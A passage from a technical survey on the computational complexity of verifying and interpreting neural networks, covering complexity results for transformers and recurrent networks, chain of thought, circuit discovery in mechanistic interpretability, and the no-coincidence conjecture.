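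Verifying a fixed-precision recurrent network is therefore in PSPACE. It is also PSPACE-hard, because on-off units can store the tape of a machine with polynomial memory and carry out one of the machine's steps for each symbol the network reads, so the problem is PSPACE-complete. Verifying the hard-attention transformer is EXPSPACE-complete, even though recurrent networks can in general recognise more kinds of text.

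The difference arises because a transformer can look back at the text it is given, so it can use a long text as a large memory that is already filled in. A recurrent network that accepts the same texts as the transformer with the $2^n$-bit counter needs more than $2^n$ bits of its own memory. For $n = 30$, that is over a billion bits, or about 67 million 16-bit units.

### A limit on the length of the text

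A text with $10^{308}$ rows will never fit into a real context window, so a developer may only care about texts up to some length $n$. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) analyse this case in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* for transformers that also receive position encodings, which represent each token's place in the text. In their main model, attention averages over all positions that share the highest score.

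Without a limit on text length, verifying these transformers is undecidable, because no algorithm can determine for every transformer whether it accepts at least one text. The proof again uses tiles, arranged in a triangle with one tile in the first row, two in the second and so on. The text lists them row by row. The first two layers compute each tile's row and column from the position encodings. If rows are numbered from 0, the tile directly below the one at position $k$ in row $i$ is at position $k + i + 1$, so an attention layer can find it and another component can compare the two. The triangle can be any size, and no algorithm can decide for every set of tiles whether they can form a valid triangle. The problem remains undecidable even if the precision grows only logarithmically with the text's length.

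With a length limit, the problem is decidable, and its complexity depends on how one writes the limit:

- If $n$ is in unary, as a row of $n$ marks, the problem is NP-complete.
- If $n$ is in binary, the problem is NEXP-complete.

In both cases, the certificate is a text that the model accepts. A text of a million tokens is short compared with the number one million written as a million marks, but exponentially long compared with the same number written in binary, which takes only 20 digits.

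When the maximum text length is written in binary, verification provably has no polynomial-time algorithm, because the problem is NEXP-hard and NEXP contains EXP, which is strictly larger than P. This doesn't show that verifying a model is harder than running it, since reading a single text of the maximum length already takes time exponential in the size of the input. Whether searching over all such texts is harder than running the model on one of them is the question of whether EXP equals NEXP. Nobody has proved that they differ, and they would be equal if P equalled NP.

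For a deployed model with a fixed window, writing the window length in unary is the more natural choice, because running the model on a full window already takes time at least proportional to that length. Verification is then NP-complete if the question is whether a bad text exists, and coNP-complete if it is whether none exists, as for ReLU networks. Trying every text can still be infeasible, since 100,000 possible tokens and a window of 1,000 give $10^{5000}$ texts.

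Sälzer and colleagues also consider texts of any length when the arithmetic has a fixed number of bits and the position encodings eventually repeat. If such a transformer accepts any text, it accepts one of at most exponential length, because cutting certain stretches from a longer text doesn't change the result. This puts the problem in NEXP. Attention here always covers the whole text and has no rule for picking the nearest match, so this bound is consistent with the EXPSPACE result above.

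| Network, reading a text once | Length of the text | Does it accept any text? |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, fixed precision | Any | PSPACE-complete |
| Transformer with hard attention that can pick the nearest match | Any | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Transformer with fixed precision and repeating position encodings | Any | In NEXP |
| Transformer with averaging attention and unlimited position encodings | Any | Undecidable |
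| The same | At most $n$, in unary | NP-complete |
| The same | At most $n$, in binary | NEXP-complete |

### What intermediate tokens add

Language models can also write intermediate tokens before they answer, which researchers call chain of thought.

In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) give a transformer the links of two chains in any order, such as 3→8, 5→1, 8→2 and 1→6, and a starting point, such as 3. The transformer must name the last point of the chain that begins there, here 2. Under standard assumptions, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can do this in a single step for chains of every length. A one-layer transformer can do it by writing out the chain. It attends to the link that starts at the current point, writes where that link ends (8), and repeats this until it reaches the end (2). Ran-Milo and colleagues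 prove that rewarding only correct final answers leads a simplified transformer to learn this method, provided that enough training examples need only a few steps. With too few such examples, training makes almost no progress on long chains, even in exponential time.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, work out what a transformer can decide about a prompt of $n$ tokens with a given number of intermediate tokens:

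| Intermediate tokens | What the transformer can decide |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0, which polynomial-size threshold circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve |
| About $\log n$ | Only problems that need logarithmic memory |
| About $n$ | Everything a finite automaton can decide, and possibly more, but nothing that needs more than about $n$ memory |
| Polynomially many | Exactly the problems in P |

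*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that nearly all known results are still consistent with the first row, which summarises earlier work. Merrill and Sabharwal found no specific problem that the small number of tokens in the second row would help solve.

The table relies on two simulations. A transformer can carry out $t$ steps of a Turing machine by writing $t$ tokens, and a Turing machine can reproduce $t$ tokens of the transformer in about $t^2 + n^2$ steps. The number of steps is quadratic because each token attends to all the earlier ones. The first simulation assumes attention that averages over the highest-scoring tokens, precision that grows with the logarithm of the number of tokens, and a slightly modified normalisation step. It may be much less efficient with softmax attention. Jiang and colleagues give the only known construction in which a softmax transformer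 with fixed parameters can simulate any Turing machine, and it is exponentially slower than the machine.

### Reaching a forbidden state

A developer may want to know whether a model that can keep writing tokens will ever reach a forbidden state, such as one where it outputs a forbidden token. Suppose the model's memory is polynomial in the size of the problem and its running time is unlimited. Li and Wang prove that transformers of constant size with a window of length $s$ can solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve with about $s$ memory cells. With polynomial windows, they can therefore solve exactly the problems in PSPACE.

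It follows that deciding whether the model reaches a forbidden state on a given prompt is PSPACE-complete:

- It is in PSPACE because, with $m$ bits of memory, one only has to simulate $2^m$ steps, since any longer run is in a loop. This takes $m$ bits for the model's memory, about $m$ for a step counter, and some working space.
- It is PSPACE-hard because any problem in PSPACE has a machine that solves it with polynomial memory. A transformer can simulate this machine, with the machine's "yes" state as the forbidden one. The model then reaches the forbidden state exactly when the answer is yes.

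A single fixed transformer is enough for the second part, because the prompt can contain the machine's rules.

This question is about one prompt, but it stays in PSPACE when asked about all prompts up to a given length, because an algorithm can try the prompts one at a time and reuse the memory. Following one run to its end and checking every run are therefore in the same complexity class. One run can already take exponentially many steps, so verification can no longer be compared with a fast run.

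In the other case, the model has a limit on its steps and its memory can grow as it runs. If the step limit is written in unary, predicting one run is P-complete, meaning that it is in P and every problem in P reduces to it. If the limit is written in binary, predicting one run is EXP-complete. It is in EXP because running the model for $T$ steps takes time exponential in the number of digits of $T$. It is EXP-hard because any problem in EXP has a program that solves it within $2^{p(n)}$ steps, for some polynomial $p$. That limit takes only $p(n) + 1$ binary digits to write, so the question "Does this program answer yes within this many steps?" has polynomial length and the same answer as the original problem. Because P differs from EXP, no algorithm can predict every run with a binary limit in time polynomial in the length of the input.

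| Limit on the model | Does this prompt lead to the forbidden token? | Does any prompt of at most $n$ tokens? |
|---|---|---|
| Step limit in unary | P-complete | NP-complete |
| Polynomial memory, any number of steps | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Step limit in binary, growing memory | EXP-complete | EXP-complete |
| None | Undecidable | Undecidable |

$n$ is written in unary throughout. The first row is the only one where the second question seems harder than the first, and that depends on P ≠ NP.

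### What happens when the window is full

Real models have a fixed window, so the amount of memory depends on what the software around the model does once the window is full. Cui and colleagues compare several methods, always with the same kind of fixed transformer:

- Some agents summarise the earlier text and continue from the summary. Everything the system remembers has to fit into the window, so it is a finite automaton. It cannot decide for texts of every length whether the second half repeats the first, or whether a sum of two binary numbers is correct.
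- Another method treats the text as a queue. The model reads the first few tokens, adds a new one at the end, and drops the first one. The queue stays as long as the prompt, so the memory grows in proportion to the prompt. This gives exactly the power of a Turing machine with that much memory, even if the window holds only two tokens.
- If the model can read and write an external memory of unlimited size, the system can do anything a Turing machine can.

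These choices also affect verification. For a system that summarises, an algorithm can in principle explore the automaton's states to decide whether any prompt of any length leads to a forbidden token. The number of states may be enormous, because a window of 100,000 tokens with 100,000 possible values each has $10^{500000}$ possible contents.

With the queue, the same question is undecidable, even though each run has limited memory. The reason is similar to the one for the tiles. A prompt can contain the complete record of a program's run, and the system has enough memory to check it. One can build a system that outputs the forbidden token only if the record is correct and ends with the program stopping, so a prompt that triggers the token exists exactly when the program stops.

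A transformer with a short context window can simulate a long computation without using many extra tokens. Li and Wang's first construction needed about $s$ tokens for each step of a machine with $s$ memory cells. In *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers*, Li and Wang (2025) reduce this to about $s^c$ tokens, where $c$ can be any positive constant if the transformer has enough layers and attention heads. With a million cells and $c = 0.1$, that is about four tokens per step instead of a million, ignoring constant factors.

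### When nothing beats running the program

Predicting a run by carrying it out takes as long as the run itself. An argument like the one for the halting problem shows that no general method is much faster. Suppose that a program A could take any program P, any input and any limit of $T$ steps, and always predict correctly what P outputs within that limit, using at most $T/2$ steps itself. One could then write a program D that works like this:

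1. D receives the text of a program P, with $n$ symbols.
2. It uses A to predict what P outputs within $n^3$ steps when P's input is its own text.
3. It outputs 0 if the prediction is 1, and 1 otherwise.

The prediction takes at most half of the $n^3$ steps, and the rest of the work takes few steps by comparison, so D finishes in time if the text is long enough. Adding comments to D makes its own text long enough. When D runs on its own text, A has to predict D's output, but D outputs something else, so A cannot exist.

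Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved a more general result, the time hierarchy theorem, in 1965. If $t_1 \log t_1$ grows more slowly than $t_2$, some problem is solvable in $t_2$ steps but not in $t_1$ steps. For example, some program that takes $n^3$ steps has no equivalent that takes $n^2$ steps. The theorem covers all possible replacements for one fixed program, so it is stronger than a statement about predictors that must handle every program.

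The theorem also has a version for language models. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, prove that transformers can decide strictly more problems with $r^{1+\varepsilon}$ intermediate tokens than with $r$, for any $\varepsilon > 0$, if $r$ is at least the length of the prompt and grows in a regular way. Their proof starts from the simulations between transformers and Turing machines. Together with the time hierarchy theorem, these simulations show that transformers can decide more problems with $r^9$ tokens than with $r$, but they are too inefficient to separate token counts that are closer together.

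To narrow the gap, Le and colleagues pad the prompt with meaningless symbols, which makes a long computation short relative to its input. This lets them show that if $r^{1+\varepsilon}$ tokens were no better than $r$, then $r^{1+2\varepsilon}$ tokens would be no better either, nor would $r^{1+4\varepsilon}$, and so on. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, ten doublings take the exponent past 9, which is a contradiction. Some transformers therefore solve problems that no transformer can solve with noticeably fewer tokens. The theorem compares transformers only with each other, so it does not rule out a shortcut by another kind of algorithm.

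Long computations are also possible with limited memory. Ryan Williams proved in 2025 that a Turing machine can carry out any computation of $t$ steps with only about $\sqrt{t \log t}$ memory. Li and Wang point out that some problems solvable with $s$ memory therefore require at least about $s^2$ steps on a Turing machine, up to logarithmic factors. A transformer with a window of length $s$ can solve these problems. Most researchers believe that some of them take exponentially many steps, but nobody has proved it.

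### Computational irreducibility

Stephen Wolfram introduced the term "computational irreducibility" in the 1980s for systems whose future nobody can predict faster than by running them or simulating each step. A planet's orbit is reducible, since astronomers can calculate the planet's position a thousand years from now without simulating every day in between. Some people who work on AI safety expect advanced AI systems to be irreducible, as ecosystems and brains may be. They conclude that the best way to predict what such a system does in an environment is to run it there, and that studying its internal workings will not offer a shortcut.

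The time hierarchy theorem supports part of this claim. Irreducible programs exist, and a transformer that writes intermediate tokens can simulate them. But the theorem does not show that any particular trained model is irreducible. Many programs have shortcuts. For example, a loop that adds the numbers from 1 to $n$ takes $n$ steps, while the formula $n(n+1)/2$ gives the answer almost at once. Proving that a given model has no shortcut would require ruling out every faster algorithm for the function it computes, which complexity theorists can rarely do for functions they did not construct for the purpose. Complex behaviour is weak evidence that a model has no shortcut, and so is a long failure to find a faster algorithm, as the new algorithm for 3SUM showed.

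Irreducibility also concerns exact predictions, while safety questions usually require much less precise ones. Anyone can predict that a strong chess program will beat a beginner, even without being able to predict its moves.

Even where the claim is true, it means only that predicting a run takes as much computation as the run itself. That is often practical, since a developer can first run a copy of the model in a test environment. The results may not carry over if the real environment differs from the test environment, but a reducible system would have the same problem.

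The number of possible inputs is usually a bigger obstacle to verification than the length of one run, and irreducibility contributes little to the difficulty. A feedforward ReLU network has no long run to shorten, yet verifying its safety is still coNP-complete. An irreducible program that takes a year to finish can still be easy to verify if its last instruction rules out every bad output.

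## Finding the circuit behind a behaviour

A verifier can decide whether a network has a property, but its answer does not show which part of the network is responsible. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out how trained networks compute their outputs, look for circuits, which are small subnetworks that produce a particular behaviour. (This is a different sense of the word from the logic circuits discussed earlier.)

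A circuit consists of some of a network's units and the connections among them, with the other units removed, usually by setting their outputs to 0. A circuit is locally sufficient if it gives the same output as the whole network on one given input or a short list of inputs, and globally sufficient if it does so on every possible input. The whole network is always sufficient, so the aim is to find a small circuit.

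Researchers can see and change every unit in an artificial network, so many expect it to be easier to reverse-engineer than a brain. In *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) used complexity theory to test this expectation and found that even basic searches for circuits are intractable. They followed earlier work on the related problem of finding the parts of an *input* that explain a decision.

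### Explaining a single decision

Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application, and the applicant wants to know why. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares how hard it is to answer such questions for three kinds of model with yes-or-no inputs. One kind of answer is a sufficient reason, a set of inputs whose values guarantee the decision whatever the other inputs are.

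| Question about one decision | Decision trees | Linear models | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most $k$ inputs reverse it? | P | P | NP-complete |
| Is this set of inputs a sufficient reason? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most $k$ inputs? | NP-complete | P | Sigma-2-P-complete |
| If some inputs stay fixed, how many settings of the others lead to acceptance? | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

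The smallest sufficient reason is easy to find in a linear model because one can rank the inputs by weight. Suppose a model accepts applicants with $4a + 3b + 2c + d \geq 5$, and an applicant has all four features. In the worst case, every feature outside the reason is 0, so the reason should contain the features with the largest weights. Feature $a$ alone gives 4, which is too low, while $a$ and $b$ give 7, so the smallest sufficient reason has two features. In a ReLU network, the effect of one input can depend on all the others, so no such ranking exists.

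Barceló and colleagues caution that their measure captures only one aspect of interpretability, which most definitions tie to human understanding. The classes in the table also do not distinguish shallow networks from deep ones, because the hardness proofs need only a few layers. Barceló and colleagues use a finer classification and some unproven assumptions to show that finding a small change that reverses a decision is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6.

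An applicant might accept a reason that fixes the decision with 95% probability instead of with certainty. Wäldchen and co-authors studied this version in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions* (2021) and found it complete for NP<sup>PP</sup>, according to Simas's *Less Is Harder Than More* (2026). NP<sup>PP</sup> is the class of problems whose certificates a checker can confirm in polynomial time if it can get the answer to any counting question in one step. By Toda's theorem, this class contains the whole polynomial hierarchy, so relaxing the requirement makes the exact problem harder. The extra difficulty comes from computing the probability exactly. Random sampling gives a good estimate for any proposed reason, but one still has to choose which inputs to propose.

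Explaining all of a network's decisions together is computationally easier than explaining one. Bassan, Amir and Katz compared the two tasks in *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024). A global explanation is a set of input features whose values determine the output in every case. If all combinations of input values are possible, the smallest such set is unique, because it contains exactly the features that can affect the output. This removes the "there exists" step of choosing among sets, so the problem goes from Sigma-2-P-complete for one decision to coNP-complete for all of them. For linear models, however, global explanations are harder to find than local ones.

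### Showing that an input is unnecessary

Simas considers the same problem for an engineer who wants to remove a sensor or a form field without changing any of a system's decisions. Keeping every input always works and requires no search. But if the system is a logic circuit, deciding whether the engineer can remove even one given input is coNP-complete.

A simplified version of the proof starts from a formula and adds one input $s$. The system outputs 1 if $s$ is 0, and the value of the formula if $s$ is 1. This makes $s$ unnecessary exactly when the formula is true under every assignment. If $s$ is needed, two runs that differ only in $s$ are enough to prove it, but there may be no short proof that $s$ is unnecessary.

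Simas also audited a small decision tree that recognises handwritten digits from 16 blocks of a picture, each with four possible values. Eleven blocks are enough to reproduce all the tree's predictions on 510 pictures from outside the training set, but 15 are needed to do so on all $4^{16}$ possible inputs, about 4.3 billion. An engineer who relied on the 510 pictures could remove four blocks that matter, although some of the inputs where they matter look nothing like handwriting. The full audit was feasible because the tree has only 121 leaves, each covering a simple range of values for every block, so Simas only had to compare pairs of leaves with different predictions.

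If some combinations of inputs never occur, the smallest set may not be unique. For example, if two sensors always agree, the engineer can remove either one but perhaps not both. Simas proves that finding a small enough set is then Sigma-2-P-complete, because the engineer has to choose a set as well as check it. Choosing a circuit inside a network involves the same difficulty even when every input is possible, since different units can do the same job.

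### The smallest circuit for one input

Finding a small circuit for one input is like solving a sudoku, in that anyone can check a proposed answer quickly, here by running the circuit once. Deciding whether a network has a locally sufficient circuit with at most $u$ units is therefore in NP. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, prove that it is NP-complete. Their reduction starts from the Facebook problem in the first section, which is to find $k$ people who are all friends with each other. It builds a network with a single input unit, whose value is 1, and three other kinds of unit:

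- Each person has a unit that copies the input.
- Each friendship has a unit that computes ReLU$(p + q - 1)$, where $p$ and $q$ are the outputs of the two friends' units. It outputs 1 only if both of those units are present.
- The output unit gives 1 if at least $k(k-1)/2$ friendship units output 1, and 0 otherwise.

The question is whether $k + k(k-1)/2 + 2$ units are enough to keep the output at 1, which is just enough units for $k$ people, a friendship between each pair of them, the input and the output.

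Suppose there are four people, A, B, C and D, with friendships AB, AC, BC and CD, and let $k = 3$. The network has 1 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 10 units. It outputs 1 because all four friendship units are on and three would be enough. The circuit can have at most 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 units. The input, the output and the units for A, B, C, AB, AC and BC form a circuit of exactly 8 units that still outputs 1, and A, B and C are all friends with one another.

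Now suppose the friendships form a ring: AB, BC, CD and DA. The network still has 10 units and outputs 1, but any three friendships in the ring involve all four people. The smallest sufficient circuit therefore has 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 units. This is over the limit, and no three people in the ring are all friends.

The same argument works for any $k$. A sufficient circuit needs $k(k-1)/2$ active friendship units, and fewer than $k$ people cannot have that many friendships among them. The limit allows only $k$ people, so every two of them must be friends.

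The problem is hard on these networks even though they have only one input, one output and two hidden layers, and every weight is 0 or 1. The size and width of the circuit depend only on $k$. Restricting the search to shallow networks, or to small or narrow circuits, therefore does not make the problem easy. One can always try every set of $u$ units, but a network with 10,000 units has about $4 \times 10^{61}$ sets of 20. As with the number of inputs in verification, most researchers doubt that any method can avoid a running time with $u$ in the exponent of the network's size. Limiting both the depth and the width of the whole network does help, but only because it limits the total number of units.

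### Circuits that work on every input

A circuit is globally sufficient if its output matches the network's on every input. Adolfi and colleagues prove that deciding whether such a circuit exists is Sigma-2-P-complete for inputs of zeros and ones.

The proof uses formulas that are an OR of short terms and are true under every assignment. The problem is to decide whether $k$ of the terms are enough to keep the formula always true. In (x OR y OR NOT x), for example, the term y is unnecessary. The corresponding network has two units for each term and an additional unit. If a circuit leaves out any of the units for the variables, the additional unit switches the output off on some input, so a circuit can only be made smaller by dropping terms. The network for this example has 14 units, and its smallest globally sufficient circuit has 12.

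Removing even a single unit can be hard to justify. The section on feedforward ReLU networks described a unit $g$ that outputs 0 on every input exactly when a certain formula is unsatisfiable. If the output of a larger network is a sum that includes $g$, removing $g$ leaves the network's function unchanged exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. As with Simas's inputs, keeping the unit needs no argument, but removing it may require a very long proof.

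For ReLU networks, the comparison between local and global explanations therefore depends on what the explanation selects:

| Smallest sufficient set of... | For one decision | For all decisions |
|---|---|---|
| inputs | Sigma-2-P-complete | coNP-complete |
| units | NP-complete | Sigma-2-P-complete |

Checking whether a set of units explains one decision takes a single run of the network, while checking a set of inputs requires considering all values of the other inputs. Only one smallest set of inputs explains all decisions, but there may be more than one smallest circuit that does.

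Adolfi and colleagues point out that one can translate a search for a local circuit into a SAT formula and give it to a SAT solver, which is often fast in practice. For global circuits, no efficient translation into SAT exists unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

### Other questions about circuits

Researchers also study circuits by intervening in a running network. In ablation they remove units, and in clamping they hold them at a chosen value. In patching, they copy some units' values from a run on one input into a run on another, to see which units carry the relevant information. Adolfi and colleagues classify questions about all of these:

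| Question | On given inputs | On all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Can removing at most $u$ units change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Sigma-2-P |
| Can clamping at most $u$ units change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Sigma-2-P |
| Can patching at most $u$ units carry over the output of another run? | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Sigma-2-P |
| Can one choose at most $u$ hidden units so that every sufficient circuit contains one of them? | NP-hard, in Sigma-2-P | NP-hard, in Sigma-2-P |
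| Does the output survive the removal of any $k$ units from a given group? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| How many sufficient circuits have at most $u$ units? | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Which units respond strongly to every input on one list and to none on another? | P | Open |

The last question is easy because it only requires running the network on both lists and looking at each unit. The question about surviving removals is also manageable if the group is small. For a group of 20 units, about a million runs cover every possible removal.

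Finding an approximately smallest circuit is also hard. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a sufficient circuit within a fixed number of units of the smallest. Under the same assumption, there is some percentage so small that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a sufficient circuit within that percentage of the smallest size. Under standard assumptions, Adolfi and colleagues also rule out several kinds of algorithm that are usually, but not always, right or fast.

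This does not rule out an algorithm that always finds a circuit at most, for example, twice as large as necessary. The proof about percentages could not rule one out, because in the networks it uses, the whole network is less than twice the size of its smallest sufficient circuit.

### Four meanings of "minimal"

A circuit can be minimal in several senses. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four, and illustrate them with a toy network that has two inputs and six units. Its output is the XOR of all six:

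$$v_1 = x_2, \quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1, \quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \quad v_6 = 0$$

The equal pairs cancel, so the network simply outputs $x_2$.

| Kind of minimal circuit | Requirement, besides being sufficient | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular unit breaks it | All six units |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single unit breaks it | $v_1, v_2, v_3, v_4, v_5$ |
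| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of units breaks it | $v_2, v_4$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No sufficient circuit has fewer units | $v_1$ |

Many methods search greedily, removing one unit at a time as long as the circuit still works. In this network, a greedy search removes $v_6$ and then stops, whatever order it tries the units in. It returns five units although $v_1$ alone is enough, because $v_2$ and $v_3$ can only be removed together, and the same is true of $v_4$ and $v_5$.

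Adolfi and colleagues introduced quasi-minimal circuits because they are easy to find for a given input. The search starts with a list of the units in any order. Removing none of them preserves the output, and removing all is assumed to break it. The next step is to remove the first half of the list. If that preserves the output, a breaking point lies in the second half, and otherwise one lies in the first half. Repeatedly halving the part that contains a breaking point finds a place where removing one more unit breaks the circuit. For a million units, this takes about 20 runs.

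The circuit that the search finds may be of little use. The search may return the whole network if the first unit in the list is one whose removal breaks the behaviour, because a single such unit is enough to make the whole network quasi-minimal. Nobody knows whether a polynomial-time algorithm can always find a subset-minimal circuit when there is no limit on the circuit's size.

### Circuits with proofs

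Most circuit discovery methods test a circuit on a sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues instead use α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, to prove that a circuit's output stays close to the network's throughout a continuous region of inputs. They join the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, and the verifier checks that the two outputs never differ by more than a set tolerance. A greedy search goes through the components from the last layer to the first and removes each one only if the verifier can prove that the remaining circuit stays within that tolerance.

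They compared this with an ordinary version of the same greedy search, which tests only the original pictures, usually in groups of three. The table gives averages over at least 100 such groups for each network. The components are single neurons for the handwritten digits, and for the others they are convolutional filters, which detect a pattern anywhere in a picture. "Holds nearby" is the share of circuits from the ordinary search that also match the network on all slightly altered versions of the pictures.

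| Pictures | Components in the network | Circuit from tests | Holds nearby | Circuit with proof | Time with proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Runways | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the circuits with proofs also hold for nearby inputs, and they are only slightly larger than those found by the ordinary search. However, the ordinary search took less than half a second on average and might have done better if it had also tested some altered images.

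Setting removed components to 0 is somewhat arbitrary, because they may never all be 0 in a normal run. Hadad and colleagues therefore also search for circuits that work when the removed components take any values they could have on pictures in the region. These circuits are reliable but don't simplify the network much, since on CIFAR-10 they keep an average of 65.6 of the 72 filters. Finding one takes about 90 minutes.

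The greedy search finds a subset-minimal circuit if adding components never breaks a circuit that works. The toy network lacks this property, since $v_1$ works alone but not together with $v_2$. Hadad and colleagues prove that their combined test for inputs and removed components has the property under certain conditions. One condition is that any values some components can take on one picture can occur together with any values the others can take on another picture. Networks with several layers will rarely meet this condition exactly, because the values in one layer determine those in the next. The proofs that the circuits match the network do not depend on this condition.

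Under the same conditions, one can also prove a lower limit on the size of any sufficient circuit. A blocking set is a group of components whose removal from the whole network breaks the behaviour. Every sufficient circuit must contain at least one member of every blocking set, so it cannot be smaller than the smallest collection that does. Finding that collection is NP-hard, but solvers often find it.

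Hadad and colleagues tried this on 50 handwritten digits, using blocking sets of up to three neurons. A network with 31 neurons has at most 4,991 such sets. For some digits, the greedy search found a circuit whose size matched the lower limit, so if the conditions hold, no smaller circuit exists for those digits.

### What heuristic methods find

Researchers find circuits in much larger networks, including language models, with methods that have no guarantees. One automatic method, which Conmy and co-authors published in 2023, goes through a network's components one at a time and removes those that have little effect on the behaviour. Adolfi and colleagues observe that this method runs in polynomial time, so it cannot always find a minimal circuit of a required size unless P equals NP. It is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which may explain why it often returns something useful.

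Anyone can check what such a circuit does on the tested inputs by running it and comparing its output with the network's, so the hardness results matter only for stronger claims. For example, a claim that no smaller circuit would do may have no short proof, even for a single input, unless NP equals coNP. A circuit found by greedy search could contain many units that together contribute nothing, like $v_2$ and $v_3$ in the toy network. It could also be one of several circuits that explain the behaviour equally well.

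Tests can refute the claim that a circuit matches the network on all inputs, but they cannot prove it. Friedman and co-authors describe "interpretability illusions", in which a simplified model matches the original on familiar data but not on other kinds of input. Adolfi and colleagues attribute these partly to the gap in difficulty between local and global circuits. The digit circuits in the table show that the match can fail even after small changes to the pictures used in the search.

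It is less clear how much the theorems imply about trained networks. The network for the Facebook problem can contain any pattern of friendships, and training may never produce anything similar. Trained networks may also be highly redundant, which would make sufficient circuits common and easy to find, but would make it harder to tell which one is the right explanation. Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against this optimistic view, because existing methods often return circuits that are unfaithful, larger than necessary or sensitive to the settings. But the methods may be poor, or some behaviours may have no small circuit.

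The proofs by Adolfi and colleagues require the circuit to give exactly the same yes-or-no output as the network, whereas in practice researchers usually accept a small change in a score. Adolfi and colleagues leave open whether this looser standard makes the search easier. Researchers can also reduce the number of possible circuits by treating larger parts of a network as single components. GPT-2 small, an early language model, has far fewer attention heads than neurons, but its 144 heads still form $2^{144}$ possible sets, or about $2 \times 10^{43}$.

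Even a small circuit can be hard to understand, as with Bollig's second network, which has only three ReLU units.

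## Short explanations and proofs supplied by another party

So far, the verifier of a network has had to do all the work alone. Someone who knows more about the network, or has far more computing power, might be able to help by supplying an explanation or answering questions. How much this helps depends on what the verifier asks for.

### Certificates for safe networks

An unsafe ReLU network has a short certificate, namely an input that violates the property. It would be convenient if every safe network had one too, but then NP would equal coNP:

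1. Suppose that every safe network has a certificate of polynomial length, which a checker can confirm in polynomial time, and that no unsafe network has one. Then safety is in NP.
2. Safety is coNP-complete, so every problem in coNP reduces to it. To certify a yes-answer to any such problem, one can translate it into a network and give that network's certificate. Everything in coNP is therefore in NP.
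3. Swapping yes and no in every problem gives the reverse, so the two classes are equal.

If NP differs from coNP, some safe networks have no short certificate, so even a helper with unlimited computing power cannot supply one. Many others do have one, such as Bollig's network whose output never falls below 0.07.

Some restricted proof methods are known to lack short proofs of certain facts. Resolution, for example, has only one step, which combines two clauses such as (a OR x) and (b OR NOT x) into (a OR b). Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution needs exponentially long proofs to show that $n + 1$ pigeons cannot each have their own hole when there are $n$ holes. Other methods have short proofs of the same fact, so changing the method sometimes helps. But if NP differs from coNP, every method lacks short proofs for some formulas.

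### The no-coincidence conjecture

A checker might settle for an explanation that falls short of proof. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has suggested that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s instead of 10%, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation, though perhaps not a proof. The Alignment Research Center, a research group that tries to explain the behaviour of neural networks mathematically, turned this idea into a precise conjecture about circuits in *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025).

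The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, in which every gate is one-to-one, so different inputs always give different outputs. The circuit takes $3n$ bits to $3n$ bits. It has the property $P$ if no input that ends in $n$ zeros gives an output that ends in $n$ zeros. The conjecture is that some polynomial-time checker, which receives a circuit and an advice string, meets two conditions:

- For every circuit with property $P$, some advice string of polynomial length makes the checker accept.
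- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice string makes it accept.

$P$ would be a coincidence because a random one-to-one function would almost certainly violate it. When $n = 10$, the circuit has 30 bits, and $2^{20}$ inputs (1,048,576) end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random one-to-one function, each of these inputs has about a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that ends in ten zeros. We would then expect about 1,024 violations, and the chance of none is about $e^{-1024}$, or $10^{-445}$. In general, we would expect $2^n$ violations, and the chance of none is about $e^{-2^n}$.

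With enough circuits, a few could still have the property $P$ by luck. In the distribution that the centre suggests, a circuit has $n^2$ layers of $n$ gates, and each gate is one of the 40,320 one-to-one functions on three bits. For $n = 10$, this gives more than $10^{4600}$ circuits, so luck is a real possibility. For $n = 20$, there are fewer than $10^{70000}$ circuits and the chance that a given circuit has $P$ is about $10^{-455000}$, so on this estimate none should have it by luck.

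Some circuits do have property $P$. For example, a circuit that flips every bit has it because it turns final zeros into final ones, and one can see this from its gates. The conjecture implies that every circuit with the property has some feature of this kind that a checker can recognise with the help of a short string.

The advice does not have to be a proof. Suppose a circuit leaves the first $n$ bits unchanged and scrambles the other $2n$ without any visible pattern. Only $2^n$ settings of those $2n$ bits end in $n$ zeros, so the expected number of violating settings is one, and about 37% of such circuits have none. The checker must accept that 37%, and it probably has to accept the other 63% too, because it may be unable to tell them apart. The second condition allows this, since hardly any random circuit leaves $n$ bits unchanged.

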